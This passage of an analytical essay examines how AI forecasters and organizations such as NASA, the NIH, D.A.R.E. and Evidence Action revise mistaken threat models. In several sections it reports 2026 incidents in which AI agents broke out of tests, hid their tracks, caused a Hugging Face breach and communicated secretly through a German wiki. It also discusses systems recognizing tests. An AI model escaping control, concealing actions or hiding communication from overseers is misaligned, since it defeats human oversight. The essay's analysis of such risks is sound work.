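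Sentinel, a group of forecasters who watch for global catastrophes, reversed itself in the same month, moving its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Croxton (2026) covered the change in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, whose title quotes one expert's plain admission. A forecasting group's main action is publishing a date, so openly changing that date is most of what a revision requires. However, Sentinel and the AI Futures Project may not be two separate confirmations. If both were reacting to signs that AI was speeding up research at one company, they may both be wrong for the same reason.

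### A prediction without a date

Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned about AI for more than 20 years. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its central claim is conditional: if anyone builds artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die (quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*).

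Yudkowsky once said that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", according to a Guardian review reposted by Currier (2025) in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*. He was about 20 when he wrote that, and he has since told readers to treat anything he published before 2002 as the work of a different person with the same name. He founded his institute in 2000 to bring superintelligence about sooner, but turned it towards safety after deciding that a superintelligence would not automatically be good.

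This response passes the first three questions, but it disowns everything at once. Readers learn that the 2010 date was wrong, but not whether the cause was ignorance of nanotechnology or a habit of overconfidence. Only overconfidence would be relevant to the book. The reviewer fairly points out that a person can be overconfident and inconsistent and still be right this time.

The claim that Yudkowsky and Soares keep is much harder to test than the one about 2010. They argue that outcomes can be easier to predict than timing, much as anyone can tell that an ice cube in hot water will melt without knowing where each molecule will go. This is reasonable, but it means that the passing of time can't refute their claim. We also know that ice melts because we have seen it happen many times, and we have no such experience with superintelligence. If their book is right, nobody will survive the first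 decisive test to record the result. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, calls such stories unfalsifiable in an essay that a forum user reposted as *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. Mechanize has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but that doesn't affect whether the complaint is valid.

Believers can answer this objection only by saying what should happen before superintelligence arrives. If modern training methods produce AI systems with aims that nobody chose, misbehaviour should become harder to prevent as systems become more capable, even when developers try harder. Confidence in the book's argument should fall if far more capable systems misbehave less for several years, including when they cannot tell that anyone is watching. A defender who replied that the real change comes only at superintelligence would be using the timing defence without giving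 a date.

### What two sceptics conceded

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would change society over decades, as electricity did, and that people could stay in control of it by fairly ordinary means. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke out of their tests were awkward for them, and they responded with a long reassessment, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026).

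They conceded that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model, and that they had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions". They also conceded that they had given too little weight to AI's tendency to be far better at some tasks than at others, which led them to underestimate how quickly it could improve at hacking.

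The second concession deserves the most credit, because Kapoor and Narayanan could have used one of Tetlock's defences. They believe that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, so they could have said that the breach didn't count because their view of AI as controllable assumed competent companies. Instead, they accepted that this assumption was part of their mistake.

Kapoor and Narayanan maintain that many of their distinctive views "have held up", in particular the "continuity hypothesis", by which dangerous behaviour becomes visible before it is catastrophic. The agents did little serious damage, hid their tracks badly and provoked a fierce public reaction. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued for continuity before the incidents, so they did not invent it to explain them. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because people can discuss only the incidents they have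 discovered, and the agents that hide their tracks badly are the ones that get caught. OpenAI's agents had also been communicating secretly for weeks before the company understood what was happening. It would count strongly against the hypothesis if investigators found a serious incident that competent agents had concealed for a long time, or one that no milder incident had preceded.

Kapoor and Narayanan call for making companies liable for what their agents do, setting standards for how companies are run, and spending more on AI control, which means limiting what agents can do whether or not the agents are aligned. They also say that cyberattacks warrant urgent action. These proposals build on their older advice to tackle specific risks one at a time, so their change in action is partial, as the AI Futures Project's was.

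Both camps can explain the summer's incidents. Someone who accepts the book's argument expected agents to pursue aims that nobody gave them, and Kapoor and Narayanan see the incidents as primarily a failure of security, so the incidents do little to settle which side is right about catastrophe. A better test is whether agents remain under control as they improve. Kapoor and Narayanan are "cautiously optimistic" that they can with the right investment, but this would allow them to blame any failure on too little investment. They could prevent that by saying now how much would be enough.

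### When "too early" is fair

Campaigners who used a near date to demand an emergency measure can't later dismiss the date as a detail. Suppose an engineer warns that a dam will fail within five years, and it fails in the eighth. If the owner needed ten years to build a replacement, the warning was useful and the error hardly matters. But if the engineer had the valley evacuated for five years and people then moved back, the warning's value depended mostly on the date. Similarly, a five-year delay weakens the case for training more AI safety researchers less than it weakens the case for halting development this month.

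A forecaster's median date can also move later simply because time has passed without the event. Suppose, with invented figures, that a forecaster gives an event a 20 percent chance by the end of 2027, 50 percent by 2030 and 80 percent by 2040. If the event hasn't happened by the end of 2027, the chance that it happens by 2030 falls to 37.5 percent (30 ÷ 80), and the median moves from 2030 to about 2033, even though the forecaster has learned nothing else and kept the same theory. Critics are therefore wrong to treat every later median as a retreat.

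Bad luck becomes a less plausible excuse each time a forecast fails. A forecaster might say three times in a row that something has an 80 percent chance of happening within three years, and be wrong each time. If those probabilities were right, the chance of three misses in a row would be 0.8 percent (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). The same applies to a sceptic who repeatedly gives an 80 percent chance that AI will not manage some task within three years and keeps being wrong.

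A forecast that gives a probability and a date can be checked. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event doesn't happen by the date, a forecast of 90 percent scores 0.81 and a forecast of 20 percent scores 0.04.

Dated forecasts about AI so far don't show that forecasters in general exaggerate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for an extremely hard mathematics test was 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent. On Cybench, a hacking test, the forecast was 62 percent and the result was 82 percent. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked at 18 months of predictions and found that expert forecasters and the public had expected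 the slowest progress. Leaders of AI companies had been a little too optimistic, since what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd also judged his own 2025 forecasts too slow. These results concern what AI can do and are much weaker evidence about whether it will cause a catastrophe.

Sceptics can also commit to specific, testable predictions. Marcus has a public bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Because the bet specifies the tasks and the deadline, neither can easily say afterwards that he meant something else.

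A single result won't do much to settle a disagreement between forecasters whose probabilities are fairly close. In the November update, the forecasters' probabilities for AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent. Whatever happens, the outcome will favour one end of that range over the other by less than two to one. Their forecast for AI that can replace the best researchers is also hard to test, because it assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown" and they are campaigning for one. If governments or companies slow down a little and the milestone doesn't arrive in 2027, the forecasters can say that the condition was not met, and they may be right. They could make that defence credible by stating now how large a slowdown would cancel the forecast and what date they would then predict.

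## When organizations learn from having been wrong

A forecaster who changes their mind can publish a new forecast the same afternoon, but a large organization may keep the tests, budgets and job descriptions based on a threat model even when several people there know the model is wrong. Research on organizational learning examines this gap between what people know and what their organization does.

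### Changing the method or changing the goal

Argyris and Schön, in *What Is An Organization That It May Learn?*, distinguish two ways of correcting an error. In single-loop learning, an organization changes its methods, or the assumptions behind them, but keeps the values by which it judges success. In double-loop learning, it changes those values as well. They compare single-loop learning to a central heating system that opens and closes a valve to hold a set temperature, and double-loop learning to changing the setting.

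Argyris and Schön's main example is a chemical company that sets up a research division because it wants to grow. Some of the division's inventions would take the company into consumer goods, which it doesn't know how to sell. A more efficient division would make things worse, because the managers want predictable operations as well as growth and can't have as much of both as they hoped. They achieve double-loop learning if they work out why they wanted each and set new priorities. If the chief executive overrules the other side, Argyris and Schön don't call it learning, because nobody understands the conflict any better. By that standard, the Trump administration's redirection of the US AI Safety Institute in 2025 was a change of goals without learning.

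Suppose an AI developer finds that its filters let through a question about weapons. Fixing the filter is single-loop learning. Adding a filter for trained scientists, after deciding that they are more dangerous than novices, is also single-loop learning, because the developer still aims to block dangerous answers. Double-loop learning would mean asking whether blocked answers are a good measure of success, given that the filters also turn away people working on vaccines. A developer can therefore revise a threat model openly and thoroughly without any double-loop learning. Argyris and Schön also point out that the new values double-loop learning produces aren't necessarily better.

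### Why experience misleads

*Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) explains why organizations often draw the wrong lessons from experience. Organizations act mostly through routines, which preserve lessons but not the events behind them. An employee who inherits a safety rule may not know what evidence prompted it, and so can't tell when that evidence is out of date.

Experience with an old method can keep an organization from mastering a better one, which Levitt and March call a competency trap. Suppose an evaluation team gets useful results 70 percent of the time from a test it has run for years, and 50 percent of the time from a new test that would reach 90 percent once the team had mastered it. Each month the old test looks better, so nobody masters the new one. An evaluator with years of experience writing virology questions could fall into this trap now that models answer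 such questions well and the scores no longer show that the risk is low.

Success is also hard to recognize, because organizations change their targets and redefine their measures. Leaders tend to credit successes to themselves and blame failures on others, and people who favour a policy often take its failure as a sign that nobody pursued it vigorously enough. When things go well whatever an organization does, its members become attached to the routine they started with, which Levitt and March call superstitious learning. A developer that has never had a catastrophe can come to trust all its safeguards, even those that don't work.

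Rare disasters provide very little experience to learn from, and arguments over liability make them harder to understand. *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events* lists wishful thinking, reliance on prior beliefs and playing to audiences among people's responses to such events. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, suggest learning more from each event by recording it in greater detail, interpreting it in several ways, and studying what nearly happened. But near misses are ambiguous too, since a pilot's narrow escape from a collision shows both that collisions are a real danger and that pilots avoid them. Kapoor and Narayanan's dispute with the believers in AI catastrophe over the 2026 breakouts involves much the same ambiguity.

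### Rockets and transplants

Managers are often told that organizations learn more from failure than from success. Madsen and Desai tested this in *Failing to Learn?* (2010), using more than 4,600 orbital launch attempts by 36 organizations in nine countries, from Sputnik in 1957 to March 2004. About 9 percent of the launches failed. Madsen and Desai used logistic regression to estimate how an organization's chance of failure changed with its number of past successes and failures.

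Past failures were associated with better later performance, while past successes had no detectable effect. The model also accounted for forgetting. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, organizations retained 89 percent of the knowledge they gained from failures after a year, but only 34 percent of the knowledge from successes. If those rates held for three years, organizations would retain about 70 percent of what they learned from failures and 4 percent of what they learned from successes.

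Madsen and Desai explain, in a passage quoted in Winnipeg Agilist's *Celebrate Failure Part 1* (2012), that they measured each organization's improvement against its own record. Their findings therefore don't mean that an organization that has just failed is more likely to succeed next time than one that has just succeeded.

The space shuttle shows how the difference might arise. In October 2002 insulating foam broke off during the launch of Atlantis and damaged a booster. The mission succeeded, and NASA barely investigated. Three months later foam struck Columbia, which broke up on its return, killing seven people. The resulting investigation produced 29 recommendations. Desai attributes the different responses to NASA having counted Atlantis as a success (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010).

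The statistical evidence is less reliable than the story. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) cite the launch study as an example of a standard method that can find learning in random numbers. If every launch in a long series has a 1 percent chance of failing, whatever came before, and the series is cut after each failure, each piece is a run of successes ending in a failure. Within each piece, the failure comes when the count of past successes is highest, so the fitted model shows successes making failure more likely. The true failure rate is constant, so to fit the whole series, the model must also show past failures making failure less likely. When Bennett and Snyder ran the method on random data, it found statistically significant "learning" far more often than the 5 percent of the time expected by chance.

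Bennett and Snyder then studied American liver transplants. The standard method appeared to show that hospitals learned from patients' deaths, but it produced an effect about twice as large in random data. In a simpler comparison of more than 111,000 operations, they checked whether a death within a day of surgery changed the odds for the next patient at the same hospital. If anything, it made another death more likely.

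Bennett and Snyder did not reanalyze the launches, and they say the extra controls in some studies may reduce the problem. Organizations may also learn more from failed launches than from failed transplants, since engineers can often trace an explosion to a part, while a patient may die of an illness no surgeon could have treated. Still, the launch study is weaker evidence than it seems that AI developers will learn automatically from their failures.

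### Why the better hospital wards reported more errors

Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, expected well-led hospital units to make fewer drug errors. Over six months, trained investigators looked for errors in eight units at two hospitals by reading patients' charts, visiting the wards and collecting confidential reports. The units' error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. Instead of having fewer errors, units whose staff rated their nurse manager more highly tended to have higher error rates, with a correlation of 0.74.

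Edmondson suspected that staff in those units were more willing to admit mistakes, and the way the errors came to light supports her. The correlation with the manager's coaching was 0.79 for errors known only because somebody volunteered them, but 0.31 and not statistically significant for errors that also appeared in the charts. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey, watched the units at work and ranked them by openness, and his ranking was close to the ranking by errors. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said her manager had made her feel "on trial". With only eight units and no way to count the errors that nobody detected, Edmondson could not show that the open units were safer.

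A count of reports can therefore put organizations in the wrong order. If one ward makes 20 errors and reports 80 percent of them, it reports 16. If another makes 40 and reports 10 percent, it reports four and looks four times as safe. A government that ranked AI developers by the number of incidents they disclosed would reward the ones that kept quiet. It would do better to take the incidents that outsiders discovered and check what share the developer had already reported, much as the charts provided a check on the nurses. OpenAI would have scored lower on this measure because outside researchers were the first to reveal the agents' use of the German wiki.

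### Recombinant DNA: a threat that people could test

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice together DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg put off the experiment. In July 1974, he and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions.

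In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, issued strict rules for the recombinant DNA research it funded, although it knew of no case in which such research had caused harm. The rules banned some experiments and assigned the rest to one of four levels of containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed one built for the deadliest germs. Some work also required weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the lab.

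In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review the evidence on K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used. Volunteers had swallowed it, and it had died out in their guts within days. The specialists concluded that inserting foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn K-12 into the cause of an epidemic. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH tried to produce the feared harm directly. Their team put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into K-12 and gave the live bacteria to mice. The mice did not become infected. Injecting some forms of the spliced DNA without the bacteria did infect mice, though much less readily than the virus itself.

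The NIH relaxed its rules in steps. It lowered many containment levels from January 1979, and in 1980 it allowed most work with the K-12 strain of E. coli in ordinary laboratories. When two scientists proposed making the rules voluntary, the NIH refused, but it relaxed them again in 1982. A version of them is still in force.

The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that politics drove the relaxation more than evidence did. Congress was considering laws on gene splicing in 1977, and biologists wanted to stop them. Wright says small meetings made up largely of biomedical researchers narrowed the question from all possible hazards to whether K-12 could start an epidemic, and then announced that it couldn't. Companies had also begun to expect profits from the technique. The dates lend her argument some support, because Rowe and Martin published the polyoma results in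 March 1979, after the first relaxation had taken effect.

Wright is probably right about the motives and the timing. But scientists have since spliced genes in ordinary laboratories for more than 40 years without causing a known epidemic. This record is better evidence than most, because the NIH had already removed the precautions that might otherwise have explained it. It is weaker evidence about deliberate misuse or work on dangerous viruses, which the narrower question had left out.

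### Iraq: missing weapons as proof of hiding

The American analysts who misjudged Iraq in 2002 had learned from an earlier failure. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme was much further along than US intelligence had believed. Iraq then hid its biological weapons programme from UN inspectors until 1995. Analysts concluded, reasonably, that Iraq concealed things well and that failing to find weapons was weak evidence that it had none.

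By 2002 that lesson was out of date. In 1991 Iraq had secretly destroyed weapons it had never declared, without keeping full records. Inspectors found that Iraq could not prove it had destroyed many of the weapons it had made, and analysts assumed it had hidden them. In October 2002 the intelligence agencies concluded, in a joint estimate produced in about three weeks, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

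UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and visited more than 400 sites in under four months. They found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and some empty chemical warheads, but no stockpiles. On March 7, 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the UN's nuclear agency, told the Security Council that his inspectors had seen no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States invaded less than two weeks later. American investigators then searched the country and reported in 2004 that it had no stockpiles.

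A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Analysts had demanded proof that Iraq had disarmed and treated missing evidence of weapons as a sign of skilful deception. The FBI made a similar mistake about sleeper cells, but the Iraq analysts had a better excuse because Iraq had deceived inspectors before. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the analysts had chosen the most plausible reading of the evidence at the time, and that their worst fault was being so certain of it.

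The government had contrary evidence. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were unsuitable for enriching uranium, and their dissent appeared in the estimate without changing its conclusion. Some CIA officers doubted an informant known as Curveball, the main source for claims about mobile biological laboratories. Their doubts never reached Secretary of State Colin Powell, who repeated the claims to the UN in February 2003.

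Better analysis might not have prevented the Iraq war. Paul Pillar, who had overseen intelligence analysis on the Middle East, wrote in 2006 that the administration had decided on war first and used intelligence to justify it, although the commission found no analyst who had changed a judgment under political pressure. The agencies did learn something, and when they reversed their view of Iran's nuclear weapons programme in 2007, they printed the old and new judgments side by side.

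### What differed between the two cases

Cheap tests explain only part of the difference. Feeding bacteria to mice cost little, but so did inspecting Iraq, at least compared with invading it. The biologists had largely agreed on what they were looking for, while the analysts had never said how many empty sites would change their minds.

The two sets of precautions also burdened different people. The NIH rules fell on biologists, who were organized, respected and able to run experiments that might get the rules relaxed. Sanctions on Iraq mostly hurt Iraqi civilians, who had no influence in Washington. Analysts risked little by exaggerating a threat, and the intelligence agencies had just taken heavy blame for missing the September 11 attacks. AI developers resemble the biologists, because they pay for safeguards and have most of the expertise. They are therefore likely to notice when a threat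 is overstated, but outsiders have the same reason to distrust them that Wright had to distrust the biologists.

People with objections could reach decision-makers more easily at the NIH than in the intelligence agencies. The NIH's advisory committee met in public, published proposed changes and invited comments. In the intelligence agencies, doubts about a secret source had to pass through several layers of officials who couldn't discuss them with outsiders.

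The NIH could also revise its rules gradually. It could move one class of experiment from P3 containment to P2, wait, and move it back if something went wrong. The United States could not undo its invasion of Iraq, but it had a gradual option beforehand. The chief weapons inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that finishing the main disarmament tasks would take months, and the United States chose not to wait.

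Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most. The cases also differed in a way that no institution could have arranged, since the Iraqi government had a history of hiding things from inspectors and bacteria don't hide from the people testing them. Trials of whether chatbots help novices resemble the NIH's problem. Tests of whether an AI system would act against its developers are closer to the analysts' problem if the system can recognize a test.

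### Surviving a risk and being safe

The biologists relaxed their rules as uneventful experiments piled up, and NASA did something similar with the space shuttle. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on several flights before 1986. The seals were not supposed to erode, but engineers and managers found the erosion easier to accept each time a shuttle came home safely. On January 27, 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned against launching Challenger in freezing weather. Managers overruled them, and the next morning the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, in which people break a safety standard, nothing terrible happens, and they gradually come to see breaking it as normal.

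*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers are drifting in the same way, for four reasons. Under pressure to produce, anyone who wants to stop has to prove that there is danger. Past success gives false assurance. The division of labour keeps warnings from the people who could act on them. Independent oversight weakens as regulators grow close to the companies they watch. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) suggests that something similar happens to users, whose trust in an AI system grows with each uneventful use while severe failures are too rare to correct it.

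The absence of disaster is some evidence of safety, so Barkett and colleagues go too far in calling that inference logically invalid. But the evidence is usually weak. The space shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch. If the true chance of disaster had been 4 percent per flight, the shuttle would still have had a 38 percent chance of surviving all 24. NASA's managers put the risk at about 1 in 100,000, which no record of 24 flights could support. An AI developer's record is an even weaker guide to its next model, because the next model can do things that earlier ones couldn't.

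The accident analogies fit AI unevenly. Challenger is the best example of false assurance, but NASA had a clear standard to depart from, whereas AI developers are still writing theirs. Barkett and colleagues also discuss the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after faulty sensor data led software to push their noses down. Boeing employees had done much of the safety certification on the regulator's behalf, which resembles AI companies testing their own models. But the first crash came only 17 months after the plane entered service, so a long run of safe flights with the new software can't have misled anyone. Oversight of AI can't have eroded much either, since there was little to begin with. In 2026 OpenAI allowed outside investigators in, but it set the terms.

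Their third case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where operators did not realize that a valve had stuck open. Most scholars explain the accident by the plant's complexity, as Barkett and colleagues acknowledge, but it is a good example of a company failing to act on a warning. The same kind of valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, and an engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged the company to alert its customers. It had not done so by the time of the accident.

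OpenAI's conduct before the Hugging Face breach resembles these cases more closely than anything in the general argument about competition does, because the company kept training after early signs that its agents were misbehaving. However, OpenAI did this for weeks, while NASA had tolerated eroded seals for years.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they chose accidents investigators had studied exhaustively, so their cases can't show how often organizations drift like this without an accident. They also concede that the evidence from AI companies, such as departures of safety researchers and repeated changes to safety policies, fits an organization that is learning as well as one that is drifting. They propose telling the two apart by timing, because a company that is learning should change its policies after new safety findings, while one that is drifting should change them after its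 competitors act. This will often be difficult, because releasing a powerful model is a competitive act that also produces safety findings.

The NIH and NASA both became less cautious after a run of good outcomes. Scientists had tried to produce the harm the NIH feared and had mostly failed, but NASA's seals had kept eroding. An AI developer that loosens a safeguard should therefore be able to point to tests in which its staff tried to cause the harm that the safeguard was meant to prevent, and to say what happened to the warnings they already had.

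## What organizations do when their problem shrinks or changes

The NIH had plenty of other work to do when gene splicing turned out to be safer than biologists had feared. An organization that exists to fight a single danger is in a harder position, because it could lose funding and staff if that danger turns out to be smaller than expected.

### The charity that outlived polio

The sociologist Peter Blau studied two government agencies in the 1950s and noticed that officials who achieved an old goal tended to find a new one, partly to motivate staff and partly to justify the agency. He called this the succession of goals. The best-known example comes from the sociologist David Sills, who studied the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, now the March of Dimes, as polio was disappearing. By 1954, according to PBS's *Polio Crusade*, the foundation was collecting nearly half of all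 donations to American health charities, although polio was a smaller threat than tuberculosis, heart disease or cancer.

In April 1955, researchers announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine worked. The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, now called March of Dimes, had helped pay for it. American polio cases fell from about 58,000 in 1952 to fewer than 6,000 in 1957. The sociologist David Sills predicted that the foundation would survive because its volunteers had already made it into something broader than a polio charity. It did survive, turning to birth defects in 1958, and it now describes its purpose as the health of mothers and babies.

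The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis had no error to admit, and it could prove this with a large 1954 trial that compared children given the polio vaccine with children given a placebo. An AI safety group may have no such trial. If it moves to a new cause, donors won't know whether it averted the old danger or overstated it unless the group investigates and tells them.

Goal succession doesn't always work. In *Voluntary Associations*, a later encyclopedia article, Sills compared four other organizations. The Townsend movement had campaigned for government pensions as a way out of the Depression. When the Depression ended, it turned to recreation for the elderly and retail sales, and its membership collapsed. When the middle class came to accept drinking, the Woman's Christian Temperance Union condemned the middle class and lost social standing. The YMCA put less emphasis on evangelism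 and more on sport, admitted women and non-Protestants, and grew. The Red Cross added blood donation and public health work after the world wars, and also prospered. The YMCA may have benefited from already offering physical education, whereas the Townsend movement had no second goal. But the temperance union also had a second goal, the welfare of the poor, and still declined. Sills warned that so few cases couldn't establish the conditions for success.

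### Whether government agencies die

Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) found that of 426 government agencies created between 1946 and 1997, 251 had ended by the close of 1997, which is 59 percent (Lewis gives 62). Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), which contributed a lot to the belief that government agencies never end, found a much lower rate. Only 27 of the 175 agencies in US executive departments in 1923, about 15 percent, had gone by 1973.

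Much of the difference comes from how they collected the data. Kaufman's two snapshots miss any agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973. If the government had founded 100 agencies in 1930 and closed 60 of them by 1960, his method would have recorded 40 new agencies and no deaths. Many of his 1923 agencies had already survived their riskiest years. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) reports that the risk of closure peaks about five years after an agency starts. Kaufman also left out agencies outside the executive departments, which may be easier to close.

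Whether an agency counts as terminated also depends on the definition. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if its name, location and functions had all changed, even if its staff and some of its work continued elsewhere. For example, Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995 and gave its remaining functions to a new board in the Department of Transportation. The reputation for immortality therefore fits agencies' functions better than the agencies themselves.

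Politics explains many of the closures. Lewis estimated that an agency's risk of termination was about 67 percent higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when it was created. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012 and found that agencies that performed poorly against their targets were not at higher risk of closure, but that ministers tended to close agencies created by earlier ministers. Whether an AI institute survives is therefore only weak evidence of whether its threat models were right. The American institute was especially vulnerable to closure because officials had set it up without a statute. Lewis found that agencies created by legislation were about half as likely to be terminated as those created by executive action.

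### D.A.R.E. and the wrong kind of result

Drug Abuse Resistance Education, or D.A.R.E., sends police officers into schools to teach children to refuse drugs. It began in Los Angeles in 1983 and reached about three-quarters of American school districts. *The Complicated Relationship between Research and Practice* (Berman and Fox, 2009) reports that more than 30 evaluations had found little or no long-term effect on drug use. *A Multivariate Approach to a Meta-Analytic Review* (Pan and Bai, 2009) pooled 20 studies and found an average effect below the usual threshold for a small effect. In the most damaging study, Dennis Rosenbaum followed 1,798 students over six years. The benefits wore off within a year or two, and drug use was 3 to 5 percentage points higher among suburban students who had taken the course than among those who hadn't.

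D.A.R.E.'s leaders first fought the research. They publicly criticized a national study in 1993, and Rosenbaum says they used lawyers to sue or threaten critics. They also argued that researchers had tested an old version of the course. Richard Clayton, who was evaluating it in Kentucky, replied in Reason's *Drug Prevention Placebo* that there was only "a slightly changed curriculum". The same defence is more reasonable for chatbot trials, since the models do improve between testing and publication.

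In 1998 a congressional subcommittee called on D.A.R.E. to revise its curriculum. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation then committed $14 million to redesigning and testing the course, because D.A.R.E. had a national network and an excellent system for training officers. By 2001 D.A.R.E.'s head, Glenn Levant, had nearly conceded that the original course didn't work, saying, "I'm not saying it was effective, but it was state of the art". Early results for the new course were encouraging, but the final results, published in 2009, showed more drinking and smoking among students who had taken it than among the comparison group. By then D.A.R.E. had agreed to adopt another curriculum, "keepin' it REAL". *D.A.R.E./keepin' it REAL elementary curriculum* (Hansen, Beamon and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of a version for younger children, but the pandemic disrupted the study, and only 24 percent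 of the 6,122 students who started it completed a usable survey a year later.

School districts had less to lose than D.A.R.E. did, so their reactions are more instructive. Sarah Birkeland, Erin Murphy-Graham and Carol Weiss studied 16 districts in four states, half of which used the programme. Berman and Fox recount that nearly all the officials knew about the research, though Weiss had expected to find that they didn't. Six districts had dropped D.A.R.E. in the previous few years, each partly because of the evaluations. Officials who kept it said that no single course could be expected to cut drug use, that their own version was better than average, or that the lessons built trust between children and the police. The researchers called this a mixture of "rationality and rationalization".

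Rosenbaum objected that D.A.R.E. had promoted itself only as drug prevention. If so, defending it as a way to improve police relations was a reframing, because few people beforehand would have taken "this prevents drug use" to mean "this helps children get on with officers". Better relations may still have been a good reason to keep the programme. One police chief said he could now just pick up the phone if he needed anything from the schools. But officials who kept D.A.R.E. for that reason needed to compare it with other ways of bringing police and schools together, and a survey showing that children liked their officer didn't provide that comparison.

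### No Lean Season

Evidence Action, a charity that expands promising anti-poverty programmes, handled bad news differently. In rural Bangladesh, farm labourers often have no work in the months before the harvest, and their families go hungry. The charity's No Lean Season programme lent them about $20 each to travel for work elsewhere. According to Evidence Action's *Exited Programs*, households offered money in an experiment between 2008 and 2011 were much more likely to send someone away to work, and ate significantly more. A repeat in 2014 also gave positive results. The programme grew from 82 villages in 2016 to 699 in 2017, according to the National Christian Foundation, and GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, named it one of its nine top charities.

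Then a large randomized trial of the 2017 season found that the loans had not increased migration, and all the other benefits depended on people leaving to find work. GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status* announced that GiveWell and Evidence Action agreed the programme should come off the list. Evidence Action stopped raising money for the programme but kept it running while conducting another trial. Karen Levy of Evidence Action told WJCT (2019), a Florida radio station, that if the charity found that a programme had no impact, "then we'll shut it down".

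Evidence Action closed No Lean Season partly because of problems with the local partner that ran the programme. GiveWell's *Evidence Action is shutting down No Lean Season* explains that in early 2019 the charity heard allegations of a forged government approval and a request for a bribe. It ended the partner's contract and decided that a replacement would cost too much given the 2017 result. It closed the programme without waiting for the second trial. With a reliable partner, it would probably have waited, and might have continued if the results were good.

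Evidence Action also had a respectable excuse for continuing. Researchers who later examined the failure, including one who had worked on the original experiment, concluded that loan officers had favoured people who would have migrated anyway. The idea may have been sound and the delivery poor, as Tetlock's experts said of half-finished economic reforms. GiveWell said it did not consider the programme "bad" or "ineffective", only unlikely to be among the best uses of money. Evidence Action could have spent years trying to fix the delivery. It has since wound down at least one other programme, which sent young volunteers into Kenyan schools to teach reading and arithmetic. Evidence Action's *Hibernating the Winning Start Program* describes this as hibernation.

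### What makes closure affordable

Evidence Action could close No Lean Season partly because its other programmes, including deworming and clean water, could use the money and some of the staff. D.A.R.E. had only the programme it was named after. Evidence Action's aim of measurably improving poor people's lives did not depend on any particular method. D.A.R.E.'s aim was also broader than its lessons, but its officers, training system and supporters all depended on police teaching in classrooms.

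Their funders also behaved differently. GiveWell published the bad news in detail and said its view of Evidence Action had not changed substantially. It expected to move its remaining No Lean Season money to Evidence Action's deworming programme, and to recommend that its main partner foundation cut its next deworming grant by the same amount. Evidence Action therefore gained no extra money from closing the programme, but it kept its funder's trust. In the earlier cost model, that trust lowers R, the cost of revising openly. D.A.R.E., by contrast, received its largest new grant to redesign its course and carry on.

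These conditions make closure easier but do not guarantee it. School districts had broad goals and other lessons to teach, yet only some dropped D.A.R.E. A drawback of broad goals is that an organization promising only to "make AI go well" can abandon any project without explaining what was wrong with it, because nothing it does could contradict the goal.

### MIRI changes its means

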